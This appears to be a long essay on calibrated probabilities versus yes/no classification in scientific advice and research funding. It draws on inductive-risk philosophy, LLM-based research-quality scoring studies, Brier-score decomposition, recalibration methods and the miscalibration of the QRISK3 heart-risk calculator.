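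The rule can lead an investigator to accept an improbable answer. If three answers have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, then with b = 1 the investigator rejects the last two and believes the first, though it is probably false. That may be fine for a researcher who wants a working hypothesis, but it would be poor advice for someone about to spend money. So even if Levi is right that scientists can reach verdicts without making ethical judgments, a person who has to act still needs the probability.

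Combining verdicts can also lead to contradictions. Audi describes the lottery paradox, in which someone accepts any hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.999. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, this person believes that each ticket will lose but also that one will win. Similarly, a funder that accepts "not valuable" for each of the 500 proposals scored 0.05 seems committed to thinking that none of them is valuable, even though the scores imply that about 25 are.

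### Values that enter before there is a probability

Reporting a probability doesn't remove every value judgement. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists already risk consequential errors when they choose methods, describe their data and interpret them. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, for example, pathologists have to decide whether borderline tissue samples are cancerous. If they count all of these as cancer, dioxin will look more dangerous and regulators may be too strict with industry, but if they count none, regulators may protect the public too little.

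The rat experiment shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 5 of the 25 tumours in the exposed rats are borderline. If the pathologists include them, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 4% of the time if dioxin had no effect. Leaving them out makes the count 20 against 15 and raises that probability to about 18%. A reader who gets only one of these figures can't tell that it depends on how the pathologists classified five tissue samples.

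*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* answers that uncertainty at the earlier stages is part of the total uncertainty about the hypothesis, and that scientists can report the results of both extreme ways of counting. This works well for one uncertain step, but with a dozen the range could become very wide, and somebody would have to decide which uncertainties were worth reporting.

Douglas also rejects the idea that scientists can leave the consequences to others. People treat scientists as authorities, so a scientist's false statement can do damage, and she thinks scientists share the ordinary responsibility not to be reckless or negligent. In *Values in Science*, she gives the example of a new treatment. If the disease is usually fatal and has no other treatment, weaker evidence may be enough to recommend it than if the disease is mild. This is a good reason for advisers to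 think about how people will use their advice. But the example depends on the adviser knowing which disease the treatment is for. Advice about whether a drug causes a certain side effect will reach doctors treating patients with either kind of disease, and a single verdict will be wrong for some of those patients.

An adviser can take responsibility without giving a verdict. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for seismologists who think there is a 95% chance that no major earthquake will come in the next few days. They should give conditional advice instead of an all-clear, telling people to leave home if being there in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. Schurz has in mind the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, after which a court sentenced experts to six years in prison over the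 reassurance given to residents. An appeal court later overturned all but one of the convictions.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, criticise Douglas's position more directly. They argue that scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone, and that using social values would make scientific conclusions less justified because disagreements about those values prevent a rational consensus. If they are right, scientists may keep their own standards for accepting findings, but those standards still would not determine what the physician or the veterinarian should do.

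### Hedging instead of a number

Often an adviser has no good probability to offer but can still weaken a claim to fit the evidence. In *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, Ward and Creel (2024) give the example of a 2021 summary of Covid-19 vaccine research, written by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency wrote that vaccination "may" protect adults against infection without symptoms, and it gave ranges for its estimates of how well the vaccines work. Scientists can also state an assumption ("if this holds, then ...") or report the results of several models.

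Some philosophers hope that enough hedging can make scientific advice free of value judgements, because nobody has to weigh the risk of error for a claim that is practically certain. Ward and Creel doubt this because few useful claims about public health or the climate can be as certain as "coal burns". A forecast that average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century might be that certain, but no one could base a policy on it. They also cite the objection that deciding which doubts are reasonable is itself a value judgement. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* raises a related problem, that even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body known for its careful statements of uncertainty, has to translate scientific claims for its audience.

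Ward and Creel defend hedging for a political reason. Governments use scientific claims to justify policies that everyone has to obey, so the claims should rest on standards that the public shares. An unhedged claim may depend on the scientist's own view of which mistakes are worse, and hedging reduces that dependence. This argument supports Jeffrey's division of labour even if the scientist's part is not completely free of values.

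### Classification as a decision made too early

The statistician Frank Harrell makes much the same case as Jeffrey. In *Classification vs. Prediction*, he distinguishes prediction, which estimates how likely an outcome is, from classification, which puts each case into a category. He argues that classification combines a prediction with a decision, and that the decision is made too early, before the person affected by it has had a say. Classification also assumes that every user weighs the possible errors the same way.

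Classification has another disadvantage when the base rate changes. Harrell imagines a sample with 1,000 sick patients and 1,000,000 healthy ones, in which a classifier can be right 99.9% of the time by calling everyone healthy. Developers often respond by discarding most of the healthy cases until the two groups are about equal. This classifier suits a population where half the people are sick, and it has to be retrained for the real one. A model that estimates probabilities may need only one adjustment, which shifts all its estimates together.

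Suppose that in the funder's next call only 5% of the proposals are valuable instead of 22%, and that valuable and poor proposals are as likely as before to receive each score. A proposal that scores 0.60 now has about a 22% chance of being valuable, and one that scores 0.90 has about a 63% chance. The funder can correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same number. Under the old labelling rule, both groups would still be labelled "valuable", and a reader with B = 2 who followed the label would waste time on the proposals that scored 0.60.

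Harrell does accept classification when the categories are distinct and the evidence is strong enough to give a probability close to 1 for one of them in every case. His example is a program that recognises printed letters. Each character has one right answer, the developers can test the program on as many examples as they like, and the user may have no time to think about close calls. Disease is different because two patients with the same known characteristics can have different outcomes. Research proposals seem closer to disease than to printed letters, given how often expert reviewers disagree about them.

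### "I must decide yes or no in the end"

Harrell argues that many decisions aren't simply yes or no, although doctors and other users of predictions often say they need a yes-or-no answer because they have to make a yes-or-no decision. A doctor can order another test, or start a drug at a low dose and change it later. A surgeon can't undo an operation, but the surgeon and the patient can choose when it happens.

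Some decisions are all or nothing. Jeffrey notes that a skater can't arrange to fall only partway through the ice. But a probability can still help the skater decide. If the ice is 80% likely to hold, a skater for whom falling in would be as bad as skating would be good should go out, but one for whom it would be ten times as bad should stay on the bank. An adviser who said only "the ice will hold" would give both skaters the same answer.

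Someone eventually has to decide yes or no, and the argument is about who should do it and when. Harrell says any classification a doctor needs should be made at the point of care, when the doctor knows what is at stake for that patient, and not in the data analysis. A funder can also keep the classification out of the model by telling its staff to read every proposal that scores above 0.125. This gives staff a simple rule that the funder can change without rebuilding the model.

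## What a score for "valuable" is a probability of

A rule such as "read every proposal that scores above 0.125" works only if the staff know what the score is a probability of. The invented funder defined a score of 0.60 at the start as a 60% chance that a full panel would judge the proposal worth funding. In practice, people often put a number on "valuable" without naming any such event. A score of "0.7 valuable" could then mean a 70% chance that the proposal meets some standard, or that the proposal is definitely fairly good, about seven-tenths of the way up a scale of value.

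### Probability and degree

Suppose funding a project costs 6 units. Project A has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth nothing. Project B is certain to be worth 7. Both are worth 7 on average, so funding either one straight away brings an average gain of 1.

Now suppose a pilot study costing 0.5 would reveal what a project is worth. If the funder pilots A, the project goes ahead seven times in ten and gains 4 each time, for an average gain of 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3. Piloting B reveals nothing new and cuts the gain to 0.5. The funder should therefore pilot A and fund B outright, but an adviser who scored both projects 0.7 would give the funder no reason to treat them differently.

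Reading the score as a probability also requires a standard for what counts as valuable. If "valuable" means worth at least 5, A has a 70% chance of being valuable and B is certain to be. If it means worth at least 8, A still has a 70% chance, but B has no chance.

Only the probability can be calibrated. To check A's 0.7, the funder collects many projects with that score and counts how many met the standard. B's 0.7 can't be checked by counting. Someone could compare it with B's measured value, but that requires a scale of value that people agree on.

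*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (NunoSempere, 2022) shows how much people's scales can differ. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compared 15 works ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, they stated how many times as valuable one work was as the other. Their rankings were fairly similar, but one researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and another's spanned 12.6. Individuals were also inconsistent. One participant's chain of comparisons made one work 400 times as valuable as another, but their direct comparison of the two gave 33. The participants spent only an hour or two on the task, and more time might have helped.

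An adviser can turn a scale into probabilities by giving a probability for each grade. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for the percentage likelihoods of different quality scores for a journal article. Each likelihood is then the probability that the article receives a particular score, but somebody still has to award a score before the likelihoods can be checked.

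### Events that someone can check

Publication is the easiest event to check, because anyone can look up where a paper appeared and past papers supply thousands of examples. But a journal's decision also depends on how well the researchers carried out and wrote up the study, and on which reviewers they happened to get. Citations measure a paper's influence more directly, but Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that they take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Replication, where a repeat of the study gives the same result, is a better test of whether a finding is true, but somebody has to pay for the repeat, and a trivial finding can replicate.

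A funder that relies on any of these outcomes mostly learns about the proposals it funds. Proposals rejected with a score of 0.20 may never become papers, so the funder can't tell whether one in five would have succeeded. To find out, it would have to fund some low-scoring proposals at random.

A panel's verdict avoids this problem because the funder can send the panel any proposal, including ones it would otherwise reject. The verdict also reflects the funder's standard. Coarse verdicts may be easier to predict than fine ones. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports that several models were good at distinguishing articles that experts had recommended from those they had not, but struggled to reproduce the experts' finer ratings.

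Whether a panel approves a proposal can depend on who sits on it and how many members it has. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would vote for the proposal. If the funder draws panel members at random, the chance of a majority in favour is 60% with one member, 65% with three, 68% with five and 85% with 25. "A panel would approve it" is therefore not a fully defined event until the funder has specified the panel's size and how it will pick the members.

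The funder could instead predict the share of qualified judges who would say yes. This share is a degree, but also a probability, because if 60% of judges favour a proposal, a judge picked at random has a 60% chance of saying yes. The funder can check such scores by sending each proposal to one random judge, though it still has to decide who is qualified.

The share of judges who say yes can also differ from the chance that they are right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) considers multiple-choice questions on which 60% of people vote for the same answer. The vote share is calibrated only if that answer is correct for 60% of such questions, which anyone with the answer key can check. Research value has no answer key, so a funder can say what share of experts would back a proposal but not how often experts are right when that share of them agrees.

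### What a majority vote throws away

The experts might all agree about each of the 150 proposals scored 0.60, approving 90 and rejecting 60, or they might split 60 to 40 over every one. In both cases, 0.60 is the right probability that a random expert will say yes. One expert's reading settles whether a proposal is valuable if the experts agree, but if they are split, it mostly shows which side that expert is on.

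If the experts are split and the funder records only the majority verdict, all 150 proposals get the label "valuable", as would a proposal that every expert supports. The scores of 0.60 also look badly wrong, because every proposal was recorded as valuable.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found this effect in real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used pairs of English sentences that 100 people had each sorted into one of three categories according to how the sentences relate. The pairs were hard cases, on which at most three of five earlier judges had agreed. The researchers took an ideal predictor that reported the exact share of votes for each category and tested it against the majority's choice. It always picked the majority's category, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained language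 model.

A standard correction reduced the language model's calibration gap to 0.03, which made it look almost perfectly calibrated. But the average distance between its probabilities and the real vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, so the probabilities were still a poor guide to how people's opinions were divided. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's probabilities with the vote shares for each item. This takes many judgements per item, and it can be hard to tell real disagreement from careless answers. A funder couldn't buy 100 reviews of every proposal, but it could buy several reviews of each proposal in a small test set.

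### Learning from publication records

Gong and colleagues used publication as their target in eight social-science fields. In each field, experts sorted the journals into four tiers: "exceptional", "strong", "fair" and "limited". A language model turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. For each field, the researchers trained three small language models on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches labeled with their tiers. They tested the models on pitches from articles that appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier. The test sets had 120 pitches in management and 200 in each of the other fields.

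Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best trained model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Two leading general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were given only written criteria and averaged 34.3% and 30.9%. In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who were individually right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied. The best trained model got 59.2%.

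This doesn't show that the model was a better judge of ideas than the editors. The survey asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, while the models had learned to predict the journal tier. An editor who rated an idea as dull was therefore marked wrong if a top journal had accepted it. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, so a majority could be two people.

The models may also have learned which topics and phrases go with which journals. Gong and colleagues reply that if such surface cues were enough, the models would have beaten chance before training. I don't think this rules out the possibility, because an untrained model wouldn't know which cues go with which tier.

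 The paper itself notes that general-purpose models, when given a list of journals, matched pitches to them by style and topic.

The trained models gave each tier a probability, so the researchers could measure the gap between the probability of the chosen tier and how often that choice was right. GPT-4.1-nano had the smallest average gap of the three, at 0.092 across the fields, with a low of 0.045 in psychology and a high of 0.142 in communication. GPT-5.5's average gap was 0.626, because it was right about a third of the time and far more confident than that. The most accurate model wasn't always the best calibrated. In management, Qwen3-4B had the highest accuracy, at 59.2%, but a gap of 0.358, while GPT-4.1-nano had an accuracy of 57.5% and a gap of 0.096. A funder that wanted to apply its own threshold would do better with GPT-4.1-nano.

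The trained models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong in every field. The most confident 10% of their predictions were correct 94.6% of the time on average, though that 10% was only 20 pitches in most fields. The editors rated their own confidence from 1 to 5 and averaged 3.58 when right and 3.46 when wrong, which is not a significant difference.

All these probabilities apply only to articles that one of the listed journals has already accepted, in a test set where the four tiers are equally common. A funder also receives ideas that no journal would accept. Suppose only 10% of the funder's proposals are good enough for the top two tiers, which make up half of the test set. With the earlier correction for a changed base rate, a 0.60 probability of belonging to those tiers then falls to about 0.14.

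The event being predicted can also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right for 46.7% of the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The model trained on the older articles predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals.

### Percentiles with a margin of uncertainty

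The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and social-science working papers and publishes the results, asks for a degree instead of a probability. Evaluators rate each paper as a percentile on seven criteria. A rating of 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research in the same area that the evaluator has come across in the last three years. Evaluators also give a 90% credible interval, the range they think is 90% likely to contain the true value.

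The interval lets a reader turn the percentile into a probability. If an evaluator rates a paper at 70 with an interval from 50 to 90, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the paper has about a 20% chance of being above the 80th percentile. With an interval from 65 to 75, it has almost no chance.

Nobody can check these probabilities directly, because the true value of a percentile is what the evaluator would choose with "complete evidence, knowledge, and wisdom". The nearest available test is to compare evaluators with each other, as Reinstein (2025) did in *Unjournal data update* for 95 evaluations of 49 papers. One evaluator's best estimate fell inside another's interval 64.5% of the time for overall quality and 39.2% of the time for open and replicable science.

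Even perfectly calibrated evaluators wouldn't reach 90% on this test, because both best estimates contain errors. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are of similar size, they should reach about 75%. The evaluators' intervals therefore look somewhat too narrow, unless the evaluators have different true values in mind. Reinstein points out that a paper's true percentile may differ between subfields.

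The Unjournal also asks evaluators which tier of journal should publish the paper and which tier will, on a scale from 0 to 5. People can eventually check only the prediction. The average answers were almost the same, at 3.85 for "should" and 3.88 for "will". Reinstein concludes that evaluators think papers deserve better journals than they will get, but the difference was not significant in the post's own statistical test.

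Using percentiles also makes it harder to combine experts' opinions. The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* notes that most of the methods it reviewed are for probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes. Many of them give more weight to experts who have predicted well before, and The Unjournal has no record of how well its evaluators have predicted.

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as the human evaluators and compared their ratings of 45 papers. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the papers, was 0.43 between pairs of humans and 0.44 between the model and a single human. The second figure is corrected because the researchers had compared the model with an average of human ratings. By this measure the model was about as good as an extra expert, though the figures are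 rough because there were so few papers.

The model did worse on the ordinary correlation, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are. The correlation was 0.34 between the model and the human average, and 0.57 between pairs of humans. The model rated papers 6.4 points higher on average, pulled extreme ratings toward the middle and gave narrower intervals than the humans. An evaluator with little evidence should stay near the middle but give wide intervals.

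### When experts reject the proxy

Publication and percentile ratings are proxies for value, and experts may not accept them. *Can AI Judge Study Quality* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a dispute over the QED Score, an AI-generated measure of a paper's originality and validity. In July 2026, QED Science, which makes the score, used it to rank the top 1% of the past year's preprints and called it a more accurate estimate of quality than journal rank. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, found the score's correlations with where the preprints later appeared "inconsistent and noisy".

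A weak correlation with journal rank can't settle the dispute, since a score that was better than journal rank would also differ from it. The company therefore took 100 cases where the two differed to experts, who gave a confident verdict on 70 and sided with the score in more than 64% of those. This is better evidence because it tests the score against a judgement of quality, but it leaves out cases where the score and journal rank matched, and the experts had no confident answer for the other 30.

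Someone who doubts a proxy can still use a score for it, but the score becomes less informative. Suppose the scores for the 1,000 proposals are calibrated for publication in a top journal, and an expert thinks 75% of projects published in one are valuable, and 15% of the others. Suppose also that once the expert knows whether a project was published in a top journal, the score gives no further information about its value. A score of 0.60 then gives a 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 51% chance of being valuable. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 69%, 0.20 becomes 27% and 0.05 becomes 18%.

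The reader with B = 2 would still read the top 200 proposals, but would gain 22 from them instead of 70. The reader with B = 8 would read everything and the reader with B = 1.25 would read nothing, so the scores would not help either of them choose. An expert who thought journals were no guide to value would assign every proposal the same probability.

Checking calibration against the proxy can't reveal these losses. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit the journals' bias toward incremental work. A model that copied this bias exactly could be perfectly calibrated for publication and still give low scores to unusual ideas that an expert would want to fund. Klotzbücher and colleagues add that if editors rely on a model's ratings, authors may start writing to get high ratings from it.

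The funder can measure the loss by asking its own panel to judge a random sample of proposals without seeing the scores. If the panel approves 51% of the proposals scored 0.60, the funder can report 0.51 to its staff instead and tell them that the number predicts the panel's approval.

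## What calibration guarantees and how it is checked

A funder recalibrates a model's scores when it compares them with its panel's verdicts and adjusts them accordingly, for example by changing 0.60 to 0.51. To do this, it needs an exact definition of a calibrated score and a way to measure how far the model's scores are from meeting it.

### The definition

A model is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

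P(event | score = p) = p

The left side is the probability that the event happens, given that the model scored the case at p. For the 150 proposals that the invented model scored 0.60, it is 90/150, or 0.60.

The definition applies to groups of cases. Suppose that 75 of those 150 proposals are in biology and have a 90% chance of being valuable, and the other 75 are in history and have a 30% chance. A score of 0.60 for all 150 would still be calibrated, because about 90 of them would be valuable, but it would be wrong for every proposal. An expert who knew about the difference between the fields would have a reason to depart from the score. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, explains that the definition doesn't require the right probability for each case because checking that would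 be like replaying the same day over and over to see how often it rained.

### Drawing the scores against the outcomes

The usual check is a reliability diagram, a graph with the scores on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

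The invented model gives only four scores, so it needs only four points. Most real models give almost every case a different score, and analysts have to group similar scores into bins before they can count anything. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* works through an imaginary cancer test on 100 patients:

| Average score in the bin | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 5% |
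| 0.35 | 10 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 85% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share in each bin, weighted by the bin's number of patients. For this test it is 0.0675, but the same test can get a different result if the bins change. If the analyst merges the bins at 0.35 and 0.45, the scores that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and the error falls to 0.0575. With all 100 patients in one bin, it is 0.0375.

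Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, avoid this problem by using the data to set the bins. Their method, isotonic regression, assumes only that the frequency should never fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and puts each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next group up, the method merges the two. If six cases in order of score have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth merge and each gets a frequency of 0.5. The first two keep 0 and the last two keep 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated model would deviate from it by chance with the same number of cases.

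### Predicting gains from the scores alone

With calibrated scores, a funder can calculate a plan's expected gain before knowing any outcomes. If the reader with B = 2 reads the 200 proposals scored 0.60 or 0.90, they should find 150 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.90 = 135 valuable ones and gain 2 × 135 − 200 = 70. This equals the gain calculated earlier from the true numbers.

ICLR Blogposts gives the example of a bank choosing the highest probability of default at which it will lend. With a calibrated model, the bank can calculate the expected profit for each possible cut-off and choose the best one without waiting to see who defaults. If the model overstates the risk of default, the bank underestimates its profit and lends too little, whereas if the model understates the risk, the bank lends too much and may lose money.

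The bank can also set the cut-off directly. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 9, lending is profitable on average when the probability of default is below 10%, whatever the mix of applicants.

Calibration matters less to someone who has records of past outcomes. The blog post describes a hypothetical image classifier that is right on half of its images, and a second model that scores how likely each answer is to be right. The second model gives 0.9 to half of the images, where the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 to the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. A user who wants 80% accuracy and trusts the scores will keep all the images, because the scores average 0.8, but only half of the answers will be right. A user who has checked some of the answers will keep only the images scored 0.9, which meet the 80% target.

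### A calibrated model that helps nobody choose

The earlier model that scores every proposal 0.22 is calibrated, so it predicts gains correctly. With its scores, the reader with B = 2 would read nothing and gain nothing, and the reader with B = 8 would read all 1,000 proposals and gain 8 × 220 − 1,000 = 760. Both gains match the predictions, but the second is 300 less than with the four scores.

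ICLR Blogposts argues that researchers often confuse calibration with discrimination. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a network gives lower scores in the particular cases where it is wrong. Yet a widely cited 2017 paper on neural networks motivated calibration with a self-driving car that needs those lower scores, because it should rely on its other sensors when its network is unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead.

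### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A proposal scored 0.60 adds 0.16 to the total if it is valuable and 0.36 if it isn't. Of the 150 proposals scored 0.60, 90 were valuable and 60 weren't, so they add 90 × 0.16 + 60 × 0.36 = 36. The other three groups add 23.75, 48 and 4.5, for a total of 112.25. Dividing by the 1,000 proposals gives a Brier score of 0.112.

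Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.60, 0.33 from reporting 0.90 and 0.40 from reporting 1. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

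Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the frequency of the event among the cases with that score. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated model gets 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it is high when the scores separate the cases well. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. It depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every adviser.

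| Advice on the 1,000 proposals | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four calibrated scores | 0 | 0.059 | 0.112 |
| 0.22 for every proposal | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Label, read as 0.675 or 0.106 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Label, read as 1 or 0 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.150 |

Merging the four scores into a label reduces resolution by only about 0.008. Treating the label as certain adds a further loss of 0.030, about four times as much. Most of the harm on this measure therefore comes from ignoring how often the label is wrong.

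Dimitriadis and colleagues apply a similar split to forecasts of whether a solar flare above a certain strength would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those of MCSTAT, a method from Trinity College Dublin, at 0.184 against 0.193. The Korean forecasts were better calibrated, with a reliability part of 0.007 against 0.034, but MCSTAT was better at telling flare days from quiet ones, with a resolution part of 0.052 against 0.035. MCSTAT is therefore worth recalibrating, because if both sets of forecasts were perfectly calibrated, it would have the better score, 0.159 against 0.177.

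### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the funder's model becomes overconfident. It gives 0.90 to the 150 proposals that should get 0.60, and 0.97 to the 50 that should get 0.90. The order of the proposals stays the same, so the model's discrimination is still 0.84.

The reader with B = 1.25 has a threshold of 0.8 and now reads all 200 proposals. Taking the scores at face value, this reader expects to find 183.5 valuable proposals and gain about 29, but only 135 are valuable, so the reader loses 31.25. With calibrated scores, the reader would have gained 6.25. With the label, the reader would have read nothing and lost nothing, so here the label is better than the miscalibrated scores.

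The overconfident scores have a Brier score of 0.126. That is better than the label when it is treated as certain, but worse than the label when it is interpreted using its track record.

The readers with B = 2 and B = 8 still read the same proposals as before, because 0.60 was already above their thresholds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a user with one threshold needs to know only which side of it each case is on, so a model can be badly calibrated away from that threshold without affecting the user's decisions. But the user's plans can still go wrong, since the reader with B = 2 would expect to gain 167 and would gain 70, which matters if the funder has budgeted for 167.

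### Correcting the scores

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to replace each score with a better-calibrated one. These cases should be different from the ones used to train the model, because a model usually looks better on its training cases than on new ones.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, raises a score's odds to a power and multiplies the result by a constant, both fitted to the data. With a power of 0.5 and a constant of 1, a score of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 3, so the new score is 0.75. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. This pulls overconfident scores toward 0.5. The correction for a new base rate described earlier is the special case in which the power is 1, so the odds are only multiplied by a constant.

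A correction with only two numbers is easy to estimate, but it can't fit every pattern of error. The funder's overconfident model is wrong about the top two groups and right about the other two. A power of about 1.4 and a constant of about 0.07 would correct the top two groups' scores to 0.60 and 0.90, but they would also reduce the score of 0.20 to about 0.01, so the reader with B = 8 would skip 300 proposals worth reading. Isotonic regression, which fits each part of the scale separately, would give all four groups the right scores if it had the outcomes for all 1,000 proposals.

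That flexibility requires more data. If the true frequency at some score is 0.60, the funder needs about 370 known outcomes at that score to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With only 20 outcomes, the margin is about 21 points. Each outcome is a panel verdict, so collecting 370 for one score would be expensive. Ten known cases may be enough to reset a cut-off, as in the test of the commercial model Jev described earlier, but they can't show whether the whole scale is right.

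*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* proposes correcting scores to account for which error is worse. If understating a patient's cancer risk is five times as bad as overstating it, one of the paper's methods trains the model many times on resampled data and aims for a score higher than about five-sixths of the resulting estimates. This makes sense for a clinic whose patients all agree on that ratio. For anyone else, it puts the adviser's view of how bad each error is back into the probability, which Jeffrey wanted scientists to avoid. A doctor who then applied a threshold based on the same ratio would count it twice.

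### When the population changes

Doctors in the UK use QRISK3, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years from factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking. NIHR Evidence's *Cardiovascular disease new ways to detect risk and improve outcomes* notes that NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, recommends this tool. Doctors usually offer statins, which lower cholesterol, when the risk is above 10%. If a score is a fifth too high, a patient told 11% has a true risk of about 9% and is wrongly placed above that threshold.

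QRISK3 was well calibrated in tests on patients similar to those whose records its developers had used. Parsons, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent external validation of the QRISK3 cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, tested it on 403,370 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. In this group, QRISK3 overestimated risk by up to 20%, most of all in older people. Its discrimination was 0.72 for women and 0.70 for men, and about 0.6 in the oldest group.

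One likely reason is that Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average. Only 5.5% of the people invited took part, and participants smoke less and live in less deprived areas than the general population. Some of the gap may come from a narrower definition of the event, because the researchers counted only events in hospital and death records, while QRISK3's developers also included diagnoses by family doctors.

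Other risk tools have the same problem as QRISK3. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested QRISK3 in UK Biobank alongside the tools that the main European and American heart associations recommend. All three overestimated risk, especially for older people.

A model can also become miscalibrated as the population changes over time. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, used QRISK3's method to build a model from the records of English patients who entered their study before 2010. It overestimated the risks of patients who entered later, because heart disease had become less common. Adding the date of entry to the model lowered the later patients' average predicted five-year risk by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and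 from 1.91% to 1.27% for men. Statins that patients began taking during the study explained little of the decline in heart disease.

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* cites Pate and colleagues as showing that QRISK3 overestimates risk in England, but they tested their own model and asked for the result to be reproduced before anyone changed medical practice. More direct evidence comes from *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which introduces a successor, QR4. In England, QRISK3 overestimated risk for patients with high scores, while QR4 was well calibrated. Both were somewhat miscalibrated in the other UK nations.

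QRISK3 can also underestimate risk. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* reports on 374,917 patients whose doctors had recorded chest pain without finding a cause. QRISK3 predicted only about half as much disease as occurred, though its discrimination was good, at 0.79. Because its scores are too high for volunteers and too low for patients with chest pain, multiplying them all by the same factor can't correct both errors, and the user needs to know which group a patient belongs to in order to choose the right correction.

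*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* reports that the developers recalibrated the previous version, QRISK2, every year as smoking, weight and disease rates changed. Researchers who apply the tool to a new group can also keep its weights for age, blood pressure and other factors and re-estimate only the group's baseline risk, as *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* does for women who have recently given birth. A research funder also needs to recalibrate its scores when its applicants or standards change.

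### Why accuracy at one cut-off is a poor test

The funder could not tell from accuracy or discrimination that the model is overconfident. With a cut at 0.5, it gives the same labels as the calibrated model, so both have an accuracy of 85%, and both have a discrimination of 0.84. But the reader with B = 1.25 gains 6.25 from the calibrated model and loses 31.25 from the overconfident one.

The solar flare forecasts show the same problem in real data. At a cut of 0.5, the Korean forecasts were wrong 27.3% of the time and MCSTAT 27.5%. Although these error rates are nearly equal, users with thresholds up to about 0.30 would do better with MCSTAT, and those with thresholds above 0.50 would do better with the Korean forecasts.

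Accuracy can also mislead model builders. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) describes a simulation of 400 people in which age and sex both strongly affect whether an event occurs, yet the model that ignored sex had the highest accuracy. A predictor can improve many probabilities without changing accuracy if none of them cross the 0.5 cutoff, while a tiny change that crosses it counts as a whole case gained or lost.

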